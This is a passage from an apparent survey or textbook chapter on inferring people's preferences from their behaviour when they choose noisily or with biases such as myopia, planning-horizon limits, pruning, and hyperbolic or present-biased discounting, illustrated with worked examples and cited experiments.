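People may also be more careful in one kind of task than in another. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways to show a robot what you want: demonstrating a route, choosing the better of two routes, and stopping the robot partway along its own route. The robot had to infer how much reward each of four colours gave on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares. The researchers fixed the overall size of the reward so that the robot couldn't make up for a wrong β by scaling the rewards up or down.

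They compared an observer who always assumed β = 1 with one who knew the true β and one who estimated it. The estimate came from a calibration round in which the simulated person pursued four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each. The observer then inferred the unknown reward from five pieces of feedback. Estimating β worked almost as well as knowing it. Assuming β = 1 worked much worse when the person was far noisier than that.

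Overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. If Nora has a donut one evening when the café is next door, an observer who assumes β = 1 gives that choice a probability of 0.12 under her true reward. At β = 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so one mistake almost rules out her true reward. Ghosal and colleagues proved that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best-fitting candidates at any β.

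With a fixed scale and little data, the effect can be large. Suppose Nora's true β is only 0.1, so she picks the café 55% of the time. In about a quarter of ten-evening stretches, she picks donuts more often than the café. Suppose she picks donuts six times and the café four times, and two observers are deciding between her true reward and one with the two values swapped. The observer who assumes β = 0.1 puts the probability that she prefers donuts at 60%, while the one who assumes β = 1 puts it at 98%. After a thousand evenings, the café would almost certainly be ahead, and both observers would get the order right.

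Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when β is uncertain. This adds little regret, although in their simulations it increased the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards. The guess should still be above zero, because an observer who assumes β = 0 learns nothing.

The noise level also affects which kind of feedback is most useful to request. Demonstrations gave the most information when the simulated person was careful, and comparisons did when the person was very noisy, even if β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A noisy demonstrator can take many uninformative routes, whereas a comparison can offer just the two that matter. An observer who assumed the same β for every kind of feedback often requested the wrong kind.

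### Eight biases in one equation

Before the question of how much harm systematic biases do, there is the problem of comparing them on equal terms. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman equation, the standard rule for working out the best plan:

V(s) = the largest value, over the available actions a, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ given s and a) × [r + γV(s′)]

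V(s) is the value of being in state s, P is the probability of each next state, r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. A perfectly rational person repeats this calculation until the values settle. Chan and colleagues model each bias by changing one part of the calculation, with a number that sets how strong the bias is.

| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | an average weighted towards better actions replaces the largest value, with β setting the weighting |
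| Illusion of control | each probability is raised to the power n, then rescaled |
| Optimism or pessimism | each probability is multiplied by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescaled |
| Prospect bias | a gain r counts as ln(1 + r), and a loss of the same size as −c × ln(1 + r) |
| Attention to extremes | the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) replaces r + γV(s′) |
| Short-sighted discounting | γ is lower |
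| Short planning horizon | the calculation runs for only h steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V(s′)) ÷ (1 + kV(s′)) replaces r + γV(s′) |

The first experiments used 20 randomly generated decision problems. Each had 10 states and 2 actions, and each action led randomly to one of two states. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule.

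Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better. An observer that spreads its belief evenly over 64 candidate rewards has a log loss of ln 64, or 4.16, so one that scores higher than this would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

### Why a known bias can be informative

When the observer knew the exact bias and its strength, all of the eight biases except prospect bias had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did, given enough data. With 30 steps of behaviour, the most informative setting was optimism at ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1 and random mistakes at β = 10.

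A perfectly rational person's choices show only which action is best. If the café is next door and Nora never makes a mistake, she goes there whether it is worth slightly more than a donut or ten times as much. If she makes random mistakes, their frequency shows how much more she values the café. Chan and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann person's policy can identify the reward completely in cases where a rational person's policy reveals nothing about it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* reaches the related conclusion that, when people are still learning, an observer can recover their full preferences only if their behaviour gives some indication of how they rank the worse options.

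Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, applied this idea to 21 simulated people whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Their program chose whom to ask about pairs of restaurants. It first asked more rational people, to find out which restaurant was better, and then noisier ones, to find out by how much. It learned faster than a program that always asked the most rational person, but it was given everyone's β in advance.

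Systematic biases can also be informative because they change the point at which a person switches from one action to another. Suppose a donut is worth 4 and the café, one step away, is worth either 6 or 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking on is worth 5.4 or 9, so a rational Nora walks on in both cases and the observer learns nothing. If she gives delayed rewards half their usual weight, walking on is worth 2.7 or 4.5. She then eats a donut if the café is worth 6 and walks on if it is worth 10, so an observer who knows about the bias can tell the two cases apart.

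The same bias can also hide a preference. In the first of the two rewards from the start, the café is worth 6 and a donut 4, and the second swaps those values. A rational Nora walks on under the first and has a donut under the second. If she halves delayed rewards, she has a donut under both, so the observer can't distinguish them however often she is watched at that corner. A bias helps only when it moves the point where her choice switches to somewhere between the possibilities the observer is trying to distinguish.

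Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a 5-by-5 gridworld with icy squares, holes that subtract 10 from the total reward, and two rewards worth between 0 and 4 each. In one layout, a rational walker took a detour around a hole to reach the larger reward, worth 4, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or 0. A walker who planned only five steps ahead settled for the smaller reward if it was worth anything, so this walker's path showed whether the smaller reward had any value.

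### Short-sighted drivers

The last experiment used a driving simulator. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, while keeping close to a target speed. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, takes the first step, and plans again. The observer knows how many steps ahead the driver plans and everything about the driver's reward except the weight on speed, which is equally likely to be any of four values.

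| Measure | 3 steps ahead | 5 steps ahead | 7 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity of inferred and true reward | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Score when acting on the inferred reward | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

Guessing without observing the driver would give a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the driver with the longest horizon revealed almost nothing, because it merged between the other two cars however much it cared about speed. Drivers with shorter horizons also merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough.

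The scores fit this explanation closely. If two of the four weights led to overtaking and two to merging, the observer would always be left with two candidates and a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If only the highest weight led to overtaking, the observer would identify the weight with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise be left with three candidates. The average log loss would be 0.75 × ln 3, or 0.824.

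The last two rows come from a different inference method, which returns a single estimate of the reward. A similarity of 1 means the estimate points in exactly the right direction, and a score of 1 means the car drives as well as possible under the true reward. The best estimate of the reward, at horizon 3, didn't produce the best driving. Chan and colleagues also made the inference easier by starting the search from the true reward, to keep it from getting stuck on a poor answer.

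The experiment shows how short-sightedness can reveal a preference, but it doesn't compare short-sighted driving with ideal driving. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so even the most far-sighted driver in the experiment looks less than a second ahead.

### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

So far the observer has known the person's bias. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer who assumed that everyone was a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10. In the random decision problems, this mistake mattered far more than which bias the person had. It could make the observer's log loss worse than if they had never seen the behaviour. Ignoring the bias also greatly harmed inference in the driving task.

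In the example of Nora's corner, an observer with the wrong model can do worse by watching her choices than by ignoring them. Suppose Nora prefers the café, halves delayed rewards and makes no random mistakes, so she has a donut every evening. An observer who knows about the halving stays at even odds between the two candidate rewards, for a log loss of 0.69. An observer who assumes β = 1 and no bias takes each donut as evidence that she prefers donuts. After five evenings, this observer gives her true reward a probability of about 1 in 2,000, for a log loss of 7.7.

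Assuming a lower β only delays the error. At β = 0.1, the log loss is 1.3 after five evenings and 9.3 after fifty.

Even so, a lower β can help when data are scarce. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three of these biases and fitted β to the biased behaviour, as if the bias were noise. This reduced regret for short-sighted discounting and for attention to extremes, though regret often remained much higher than with the correct model. For a person with both biases at a strength of 0.5, average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model. On this scale, 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than acting at random.

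Fitting β did not help with optimism. For a short-sighted person, the best β stayed much the same from one reward to another, so a value learned in calibration worked for other rewards. For an optimist, the best β varied more, and at some strengths of optimism no combination of reward and β came close to reproducing the behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour well, but about equally well for every reward, so the observer could not tell which reward was right.

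Another option is to lower β only for choices that look biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias. Suppose three people fall for a fallacy and one does not. With a single β for everyone, training would favour the fallacy. If β is instead 0.1 for each of the three and 0.9 for the fourth, training favours the correct answer, because 0.9 is more than 3 × 0.1. Horter and colleagues report that the method still works when biased choices outnumber correct ones by three to one. But unlike ordinary noise models, it needs some way of recognising the bias.

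### Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength

An observer will rarely know the exact strength of a bias. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the kind of bias was often much more important. An observer who assumed the right kind but the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed random mistakes (the Boltzmann model). An observer who mistook planning only a few steps ahead for a low discount factor, or the reverse, also did better than one who used the Boltzmann model.

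The opening example, in which Nora has donuts on two evenings and a café meal on the third, shows the same thing on a small scale. If she gives delayed rewards half their usual weight, an observer who knows this infers a probability of 0.90 that she prefers the café. An observer who thinks the weight is 0.6 infers 0.88, and one who thinks it is 0.8 still infers 0.73. Only an observer who ignores the bias gets her preference wrong, inferring 0.31. In this example, the error grows gradually as the observer's estimate of the bias gets worse, and even a partial correction is much better than none.

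It is harder for an observer to benefit from a person's bias than to avoid its harm. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an observer needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) reports mixed results on learning such a model from behaviour.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

Chan and colleagues conclude that irrationality "fundamentally helps" reward inference, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, that some biases help at some strengths if the observer models them correctly. Many settings, particularly extreme ones, made inference worse. The statistical comparison used the best setting of each bias, chosen after the results were in, but no one can choose how biased a person is. The second-best setting, n = 0.1, is also an odd example of its bias, because it makes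 people believe that all outcomes are almost equally likely and so underestimate their control over events.

There were also few candidate rewards, with 64 in the random problems, 25 in the gridworld and 4 in the driving task. Limiting the observer to so few candidates gives it a lot of information about the reward in advance, and removes most of the ambiguity that comes with an unrestricted reward function.

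The table's formula for hyperbolic discounting leaves out the bias's best-known feature, which is that people may plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller one when it is close. Under this formula, a single reward R that is D steps away is worth R ÷ (1 + kDR). With k = 0.1, a donut worth 4 now beats a café meal worth 6 one step later, which counts as 3.75. Ten steps earlier, the values are 0.80 and 0.79. The donut is still ahead, and it stays ahead however early the choice is made, because each step of delay adds the same amount, k, to 1 ÷ value for both options.

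The usual hyperbolic formula, R ÷ (1 + kD), does produce a change of mind. With k = 1, the donut is worth more than the café when it is available now (4 against 3), but ten steps earlier the café is worth more (0.50 against 0.36). We can therefore learn little from the simulations about people who abandon their own plans.

All the people in these experiments were simulated because, with real people, the researchers could not choose the bias and would have no independent record of the true reward to check the answer against. Ghosal and colleagues used seven real volunteers, and knew the true reward because they told the volunteers which colours to seek and which to avoid. Each volunteer gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers made the demonstrations deliberately hard by using a slippery grid that moved six steps a second. Fitting β improved inference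 from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which the volunteers answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

That study supports estimating the noise level, but it used seven people with assigned goals, so it can't show whether naturally occurring biases are informative. A larger data set gives reason for caution about more elaborate human models. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used data from 60 people who moved through a gridworld in which each of three colours was either safe or penalised. Some people just tried to score points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score, so they had a reason to show which colours were safe.

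An observer who assumed that people were teaching inferred their preferences less accurately than one who assumed they were just scoring points. This held even for the people who were trying to teach, though for them the difference was small and not statistically significant. The teaching model came from cognitive science, fitted these people's behaviour and predicted it fairly well. Estimating how much each person was teaching did not help. Teaching is not a bias, but the result is a warning that an observer can be broadly right about how people behave and still infer their preferences less accurately than with a simpler model.

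Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that they reveal more about their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested a related idea by teaching people to judge pairs of routes by a rule, such as the total reward collected or how far each decision fell short of the best one. People followed the rule closely in the task where they had learned it. In a follow-up that required applying the rule in a new setting, the training had no effect for one of the rules, possibly because the procedure was too tiring.

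## Short-sighted planning

People often act short-sightedly without any training. A person plans myopically when later rewards influence a choice less than the person's own reward function justifies. Consistently caring little about the future, or disliking the wait itself, can look the same from outside. An observer needs to tell these apart because someone who overlooks a better option needs different help from someone who doesn't want to wait for it.

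### Three people who take the snack

Ana, Ben and Cleo each stand between a kiosk one step away and a restaurant five steps away in the other direction. Each can eat only once. A snack from the kiosk is worth 1 to each of them, and dinner at the restaurant is worth θ, which the observer wants to infer.

Ana has a discount factor of 0.7. The snack is worth 0.7 to her and dinner is worth 0.7⁵ × θ, or 0.168θ, so she takes the snack unless θ exceeds about 4.16. Her discounting is steep but consistent. Choosing an hour earlier would shrink both values by the same factor and leave her choice unchanged, so she never abandons a plan just because time has passed. If she really cares that little about later rewards, the snack is the right choice for her.

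Ben has a planning horizon of three steps. He gives full weight to every reward within three steps and ignores the rest. Dinner is beyond his horizon, so he takes the snack whatever θ is. He would change his mind if someone reminded him of the restaurant and θ was above 1.

Cleo looks all the way ahead and does not discount, but each step she spends hungry reduces her reward by 0.79. Including the wait, the snack is worth 0.21 to her and dinner is worth θ − 3.95, so she too chooses dinner only if θ exceeds 4.16. Her wish to eat soon is part of her reward function, and a system that serves her should respect it.

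The three behave alike when the restaurant is at this spot, but not if it moves. The table gives the value dinner must exceed before each of them chooses it, and the same figures for someone who discounts at 0.95.

| Distance to the restaurant | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1.43 | 1 | 1.79 | 1.05 |
| 3 steps | 2.04 | 1 | 2.58 | 1.11 |
| 5 steps | 4.16 | never chooses it | 4.16 | 1.23 |
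| 10 steps | 24.8 | never chooses it | 8.11 | 1.59 |

Raising the stakes also helps. If both meals double in value, Ana's choice stays the same because discounting multiplies the value of each meal, but Cleo's can change because her cost of waiting stays fixed. With θ = 3 she takes the snack, but when the values double to 2 for the snack and 6 for dinner, she goes to the restaurant.

Ana and Ben are harder to tell apart if the number of steps Ben looks ahead varies. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) models a general reluctance to look ahead as a fixed chance of stopping at each step. If that chance is 0.3, a person considers the fifth step with probability 0.7⁵, so on average a reward there gets exactly the weight that Ana gives it. Ben is easier to distinguish from Ana if he always stops after the third step, because no discount factor gives full weight to that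 step and none to the fourth.

### What the observer gets wrong

Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95 for everyone. When Ana takes the snack, the observer concludes that θ is below 1.23, though it may be 4.

That mistake matters if the restaurant moves next to the kiosk. Suppose the observer initially considered all values of θ from 0 to 10 equally likely. After seeing Ana's choice, the observer's average estimate is 0.61, so a system acting on it would buy her the snack. An observer who knew her discount factor would conclude only that θ is below 4.16. The average estimate would then be 2.08, and a system acting on it would buy her dinner. If θ is 4, the first system leaves her worse off by 3.

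This error grows with the gap between the assumed and true discount factors and with the delay between the rewards. The observer's cut-off for θ is too low by a factor of (assumed discount factor ÷ true discount factor)ⁿ, where n is the number of steps between the two rewards. For Ana this is (0.95 ÷ 0.7)⁴, or 3.4. If her discount factor were 0.9, it would be 1.24, and with 20 steps between the rewards it would be 2.9. The theorems on a wrong discount factor allow much larger errors, but the error is limited here because the observer already knows every reward except θ.

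Ben's short horizon can make preference inference badly wrong. An observer who knew his horizon would learn nothing from his choice about θ, the value of dinner. One who instead assumes a discount factor of 0.95 concludes that θ is below 1.23, even if it is 1,000. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help. If Ben follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 but sees only three steps ahead, he takes the snack 73% of the time. An observer who also assumes β = 1 then infers that θ is −0.06.

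The error also doesn't shrink steadily as Ben's horizon grows. A horizon of four steps misleads the observer as much as a horizon of three, but with a horizon of five, Ben would choose dinner whenever θ was above 1. Similarly, in Chan and colleagues' icy gridworld, when a walker with a horizon of four steps or fewer takes the nearer reward, a Boltzmann observer concludes that this reward can't be much worse than the other.

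Ben is an extreme case, since most people have some idea of what lies beyond the point where they stop calculating. If Ben vaguely expected good food in the restaurant's direction, he might walk that way. His choice would then reveal something about his rough estimate of dinner's value, which might be far from what dinner is worth to him.

### When myopia does no harm

If every option pays off after the same delay, steep discounting leaves the inferred ranking correct, as it did for Nora when both places to eat were one step away. But the observer can still misjudge how strong the preference is. Suppose Ana discounts steeply and chooses between two restaurants, both five steps away. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 per step and infers values from how often she picks each restaurant will estimate the difference in value at 22% of its true size.

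This protection applies only when the options being compared are equally delayed. Suppose Ana values a good dinner 2 units more than a plain one, and a good film 1 unit more than a dull one. She chooses dinners five steps ahead and films one step ahead. The observer estimates the differences at 0.43 for dinners and 0.74 for films, so films appear to matter more to her. A system that relied on these estimates and could improve only one of the two would improve her film, even though she values the better dinner more.

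Equal delays are harmless for Ben only when they fall within his planning horizon. He reliably picks the better restaurant when both are three steps away, but when both are five steps away he has no basis for choosing, and the observer will probably think he is indifferent.

An observer can also safely ignore myopia when the nearest good thing lies on the way to the best one, because short-sighted and far-sighted people then do the same thing.

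### Whether people plan at all

To measure how far ahead someone plans, researchers usually have to assume what the person wants, just as an observer inferring preferences has to assume how far ahead the person plans. *Do People Plan?* (Bone, Hey and Suckling, 2006) instead used a game that required assuming only that people prefer more money to less.

The player chooses up or down, chance determines which of two branches follows, the player chooses again, and chance determines the payoff. In one version, the payoffs in pounds were as follows.

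| First choice | Branch picked by chance | Second choice: up | Second choice: down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | A | 8 or 13 | 16 or 8 |
| Up | B | 6 or 20 | 6 or 18 |
| Down | C | 15 or 17 | 2 or 4 |
| Down | D | 20 or 8 | 8 or 0 |

Someone who averages all the payoffs and ignores the second choice will go up, where the average is £11.88, compared with £9.25 for going down. But a sensible player will never choose the poor pairs at the second step. Without them, going up leads to £6, £8, £16 or £20, and going down leads to £8, £15, £17 or £20. Ranked from lowest to highest, each payoff from going down is at least as good as the corresponding payoff from going up, so a player who plans should go down whatever their attitude to risk.

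More than half the participants appeared not to plan. Wired-Gov (2007) reports that in one experiment 36% made the best first choice and 97% made the best second one, so participants understood the payoffs well enough when a choice was in front of them. They improved little over four attempts, and did no better when a partner with the same payoff made the second choice. An observer who assumed full planning, and didn't already know that people like money, might infer that most participants preferred smaller sums, because they chose the half of the tree that leads to them.

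Hey and Knoll (2006), in *How Far Ahead Do People Plan?*, extended the game to three choices and 64 payoffs. They estimated that 41.7% of their 92 participants did not plan ahead at all, 58.2% planned to the end, and almost nobody planned just one step ahead. This split depends on how Hey and Knoll modelled mistakes. In the version that could separate all three groups, 26 of 184 attempts exactly matched the path of a one-step planner. Hey and Knoll attribute these to slips by the other two groups, and assume that people slip 29% of the time at the second choice. Planning also took effort, because players had to click on each payoff to see it and could not use paper.

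### How deep people search in games

Evidence from board games suggests that people plan much further ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a version of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a program to people's choices that searches promising sequences of moves, drops poor ones and sometimes misses features of the board. The program matched those choices best with a planning depth of 4 to 6 moves, counting the opponent's.

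Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session among 30 people who played five sessions in the laboratory, and it also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app. In a separate experiment with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, people planned further ahead when they had more time, but they also overlooked more, so they played no better.

Changes in the estimated depth are more trustworthy than the estimates themselves. Players reported looking less far ahead than the program's estimates, and earlier studies also found lower figures. The program often keeps searching after it has settled on a move, and van Opheusden and colleagues got lower estimates when they made it stop sooner. It also plans later moves only loosely, so a depth of five doesn't mean five definite moves.

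Beginners seem to look much less far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026), Collins, Zhang and colleagues had 302 people play board games that were almost all new to them, one round of each. Over 9,892 moves, a program that looks one step ahead predicted their choices better than one that searches about five steps deep. The one-step program was the best predictor of the three tested in 37 of 41 games. The deeper program also judged positions in a more sophisticated way, so search depth may not account for the whole difference. Late in a game, when fewer moves remained, the deeper program predicted people's moves about as well.

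The same person can also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, asked people to trace a path through all the gems on a grid without crossing the same point twice. The 90 problems required planning between one and eight gems ahead. A planning model with the minimum depth each problem required best matched the first attempts of the 65 people who tried nearly all the problems. These 65 were the most persistent of 160 recruits, so others may adapt less well.

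An observer can't measure someone's planning horizon in one task and assume it holds in another. A chess player who searches many moves ahead may look only one move ahead in an unfamiliar game.

### Planning that stops at a loss

Planning horizons can also vary within a single decision. Huys and colleagues had 46 volunteers move between six states, with a choice of two moves from each. Every move won or lost points, and people had to plan two to eight moves ahead, which meant up to 256 possible sequences. The largest gain was 140 points, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group.

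People tended to stop considering a sequence once it reached a large loss, even when a larger gain came just after it. Huys and colleagues call this pruning. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. Pruning didn't reduce points in the group with losses of 140, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. People in the other groups lost points by pruning, but pruned about as much. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* replicated the basic finding and found no difference between depressed and healthy participants.

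An observer who doesn't account for pruning will mistake pruning for a strong dislike of losses. Suppose a loss of 100 leads to a gain of 140, so the sequence is worth +40. Someone who stops thinking at the loss values the sequence at −100. To match that value, an observer who assumes full planning must treat the loss as though it felt like 240, or 2.4 times its size. If the loss were 70 and the gain still 140, the loss would have to feel like 210, or three times its size.

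When Huys and colleagues allowed for both dislike of losses and pruning, they estimated that people weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, and they still found strong evidence of pruning. A system that mistook all the pruning for dislike of losses would steer people away from losses they would gladly accept once they saw what followed.

### Inferring the horizon together with the reward

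An observer who doesn't know Ben's horizon can sometimes infer it together with θ. Suppose his horizon is either three or ten steps, he doesn't discount within it, and dinner is worth either 0.5 or 4. When the restaurant is five steps away, he takes the snack. This rules out only one combination, a ten-step horizon with a dinner worth 4. When the restaurant is three steps away, he chooses dinner. Only a three-step horizon with a dinner worth 4 fits both choices.

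But if Ana's dinner is worth 3, she makes the same two choices as Ben. To tell them apart, the observer has to see what each chooses when the distant dinner is better, because a good enough dinner will attract Ana but not Ben.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) develops a general method for this kind of inference. A person's inference budget is the amount of computation they do before acting, such as the number of steps they search. The method assigns every budget up to some maximum a weight based on how well it explains the behaviour. This takes little computation because a twenty-step search passes through all the shorter ones.

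In one example, a walker prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but heads for the blue star when walls make the route to the orange one hard to work out. The Boltzmann model can't explain this, because it makes the probability of a choice depend on the choice's value and not on how hard that value is to calculate. An observer who knows how much planning the walker can do could offer a hint about the first turn.

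Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated walkers in mazes with five exits, using search budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. It predicted the next move correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, so the researchers attribute the remaining errors to wrongly inferred rewards. The test favoured the method because the simulated walkers planned exactly as it assumed.

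In chess, the inferred budgets rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time available, as expected. Prediction accuracy improved only slightly, from 43.8% to 44.2% when the researchers grouped players by strength. The experiment assumed that players wanted to win, so it supports the method as a measure of planning rather than of preferences.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) treats people as planners who do a limited search, act, and then plan again. An observer using this model can learn someone's goal from a plan that fails.

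Data from several people can help if they all want the same thing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) infers one shared reward function and a separate discount factor for each person. Yao, Pan and colleagues note that leaving the discount factors unknown increases the number of reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. The shared reward is also a strong assumption. If Ana liked the restaurant less than her neighbour did, the method could wrongly infer that she is impatient.

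Assuming a horizon different from the person's own can improve the inferred reward. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, when demonstrations are scarce, assuming a shorter horizon can make the inferred reward work better in new situations. But in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), a robot inferred what a simulated person, Alice, wanted from the state in which she had left her surroundings, and it did worse when it assumed too short a horizon for her. When it assumed too long a horizon, it still learned what to avoid but was worse at inferring what else she wanted.

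### Foresight that changes with the situation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the planning depth change from moment to moment. The data are recordings of 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The method learns one reward function and several policies for it, each with a different planning depth, then estimates how much weight to give each depth in each situation. The table shows how often three versions predicted a person's next action in episodes held back from training.

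| Assumed planning depth | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |

A program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward did better still, at 68.9% and 79.4%. The inferred planning depth fell when pedestrians were close to a vehicle but rose when drivers were close to the car in front. The highway result is shaky because each driver's estimated shift varied a lot between training runs.

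The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. Kim and colleagues found that the rewards from their method and from the standard one, which assumes unlimited planning, had an average correlation of about 0.75 for road crossing and 0.86 on the highway. Two runs of the same method correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 for road crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway, so ignoring limited foresight changed the inferred rewards only slightly more than rerunning the training did. Both methods inferred that pedestrians preferred moving forward to standing still in all ten kinds of road situation compared, although people stood still more often than they moved forward in six of them.

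This is reassuring about mild short-sightedness, but it provides little evidence about Ben. Every policy in the study, however shallow, included a learned estimate of what lay beyond its horizon, so none of them treated a distant goal as worthless. Highly correlated reward functions can also still rank policies differently, and Kim and colleagues had no record of what each person really valued, so they couldn't check which reward was closer to it.

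## Hyperbolic discounting and present bias

Ana cared little about later rewards, but unlike many people, she never dropped a plan just because time had passed. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) repeats an example from the economist Richard Thaler. People who prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. In both cases, getting the second apple means waiting one more day. Someone who held to both answers would wait a year for two apples and then, with one day left, ask for one apple instead. Economists call this a preference reversal.

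A person whose preferences reverse chooses differently between the same two options at different times. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor has to explain the change some other way, often by inferring a taste that the person doesn't have.

### Two formulas for impatience

Psychologists usually describe such reversals with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight

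1 ÷ (1 + k × t)

where a larger k means more impatience. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. With k = 1 per day, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days ahead, the same two sums count as 100 ÷ 31 = 3.23 and 110 ÷ 32 = 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. The first day of waiting halves a reward's value, while the thirty-first takes off only about 3%. Under exponential discounting, which uses a constant discount factor, the order of the two sums would never change.

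Economists more often use a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting:

value now = immediate reward + b × (δ × reward in one step + δ² × reward in two steps + …)

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor and b is the present-bias factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of every reward except the immediate one. When b = 1, there is no present bias. Economists write b as β, but it is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann model.

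Nora gives delayed rewards half their usual weight, which is beta-delta discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. One step before the street corner, the donut is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8 and the meal 0.5 × 0.81 × 6 = 2.43, so she sets out for the café. At the corner, the donut is worth 4 and the meal 0.5 × 0.9 × 6 = 2.7, so she stops for a donut.

Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces a preference reversal, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Even a limited planning horizon like Ben's can produce one when a distant reward comes within that horizon. Yet the survey by Rawat and Rust formulates preference inference, in both economics and machine learning, with a constant discount factor.

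### Paying for the gym and going home

People who discount hyperbolically can behave quite differently depending on how they expect to act later. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) use a gym example to distinguish three kinds of planner.

Dana can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefits one step later. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits and 0 for going home. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

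- At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16 ÷ 2 + 30 ÷ 3 = +1, so it beats going home.
- Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30 ÷ 2 = −1, so going home beats it.

A *naive* planner chooses the plan that looks best now and assumes she will stick to it. Naive Dana buys the membership, then goes home without exercising. A *sophisticated* planner correctly predicts her later choices. Sophisticated Dana knows she would not exercise, so she goes home without buying the membership. A *resolute* planner sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so resolute Dana buys the membership and exercises.

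Resolute people can still seem erratic to an observer. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person at a fork can take a reward of 2 immediately or a reward of 3 one step later. Someone who starts at the fork takes the 2, because the delay reduces the value of the 3 to 1.5. Someone who starts two steps earlier compares 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 with 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, plans to take the 3, and sticks to that plan at the fork. The two people have identical preferences, but an observer who records only where people are and what they do sees them make opposite choices in the same place.

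### What an exponential observer concludes

Suppose an observer watches many naive people who have Dana's rewards and make random mistakes as in the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Buying a membership seems worth 1 more to them than going home, so 73% buy one. Once they are members, exercising seems worth 1 less than going home, so 73% of the members go home.

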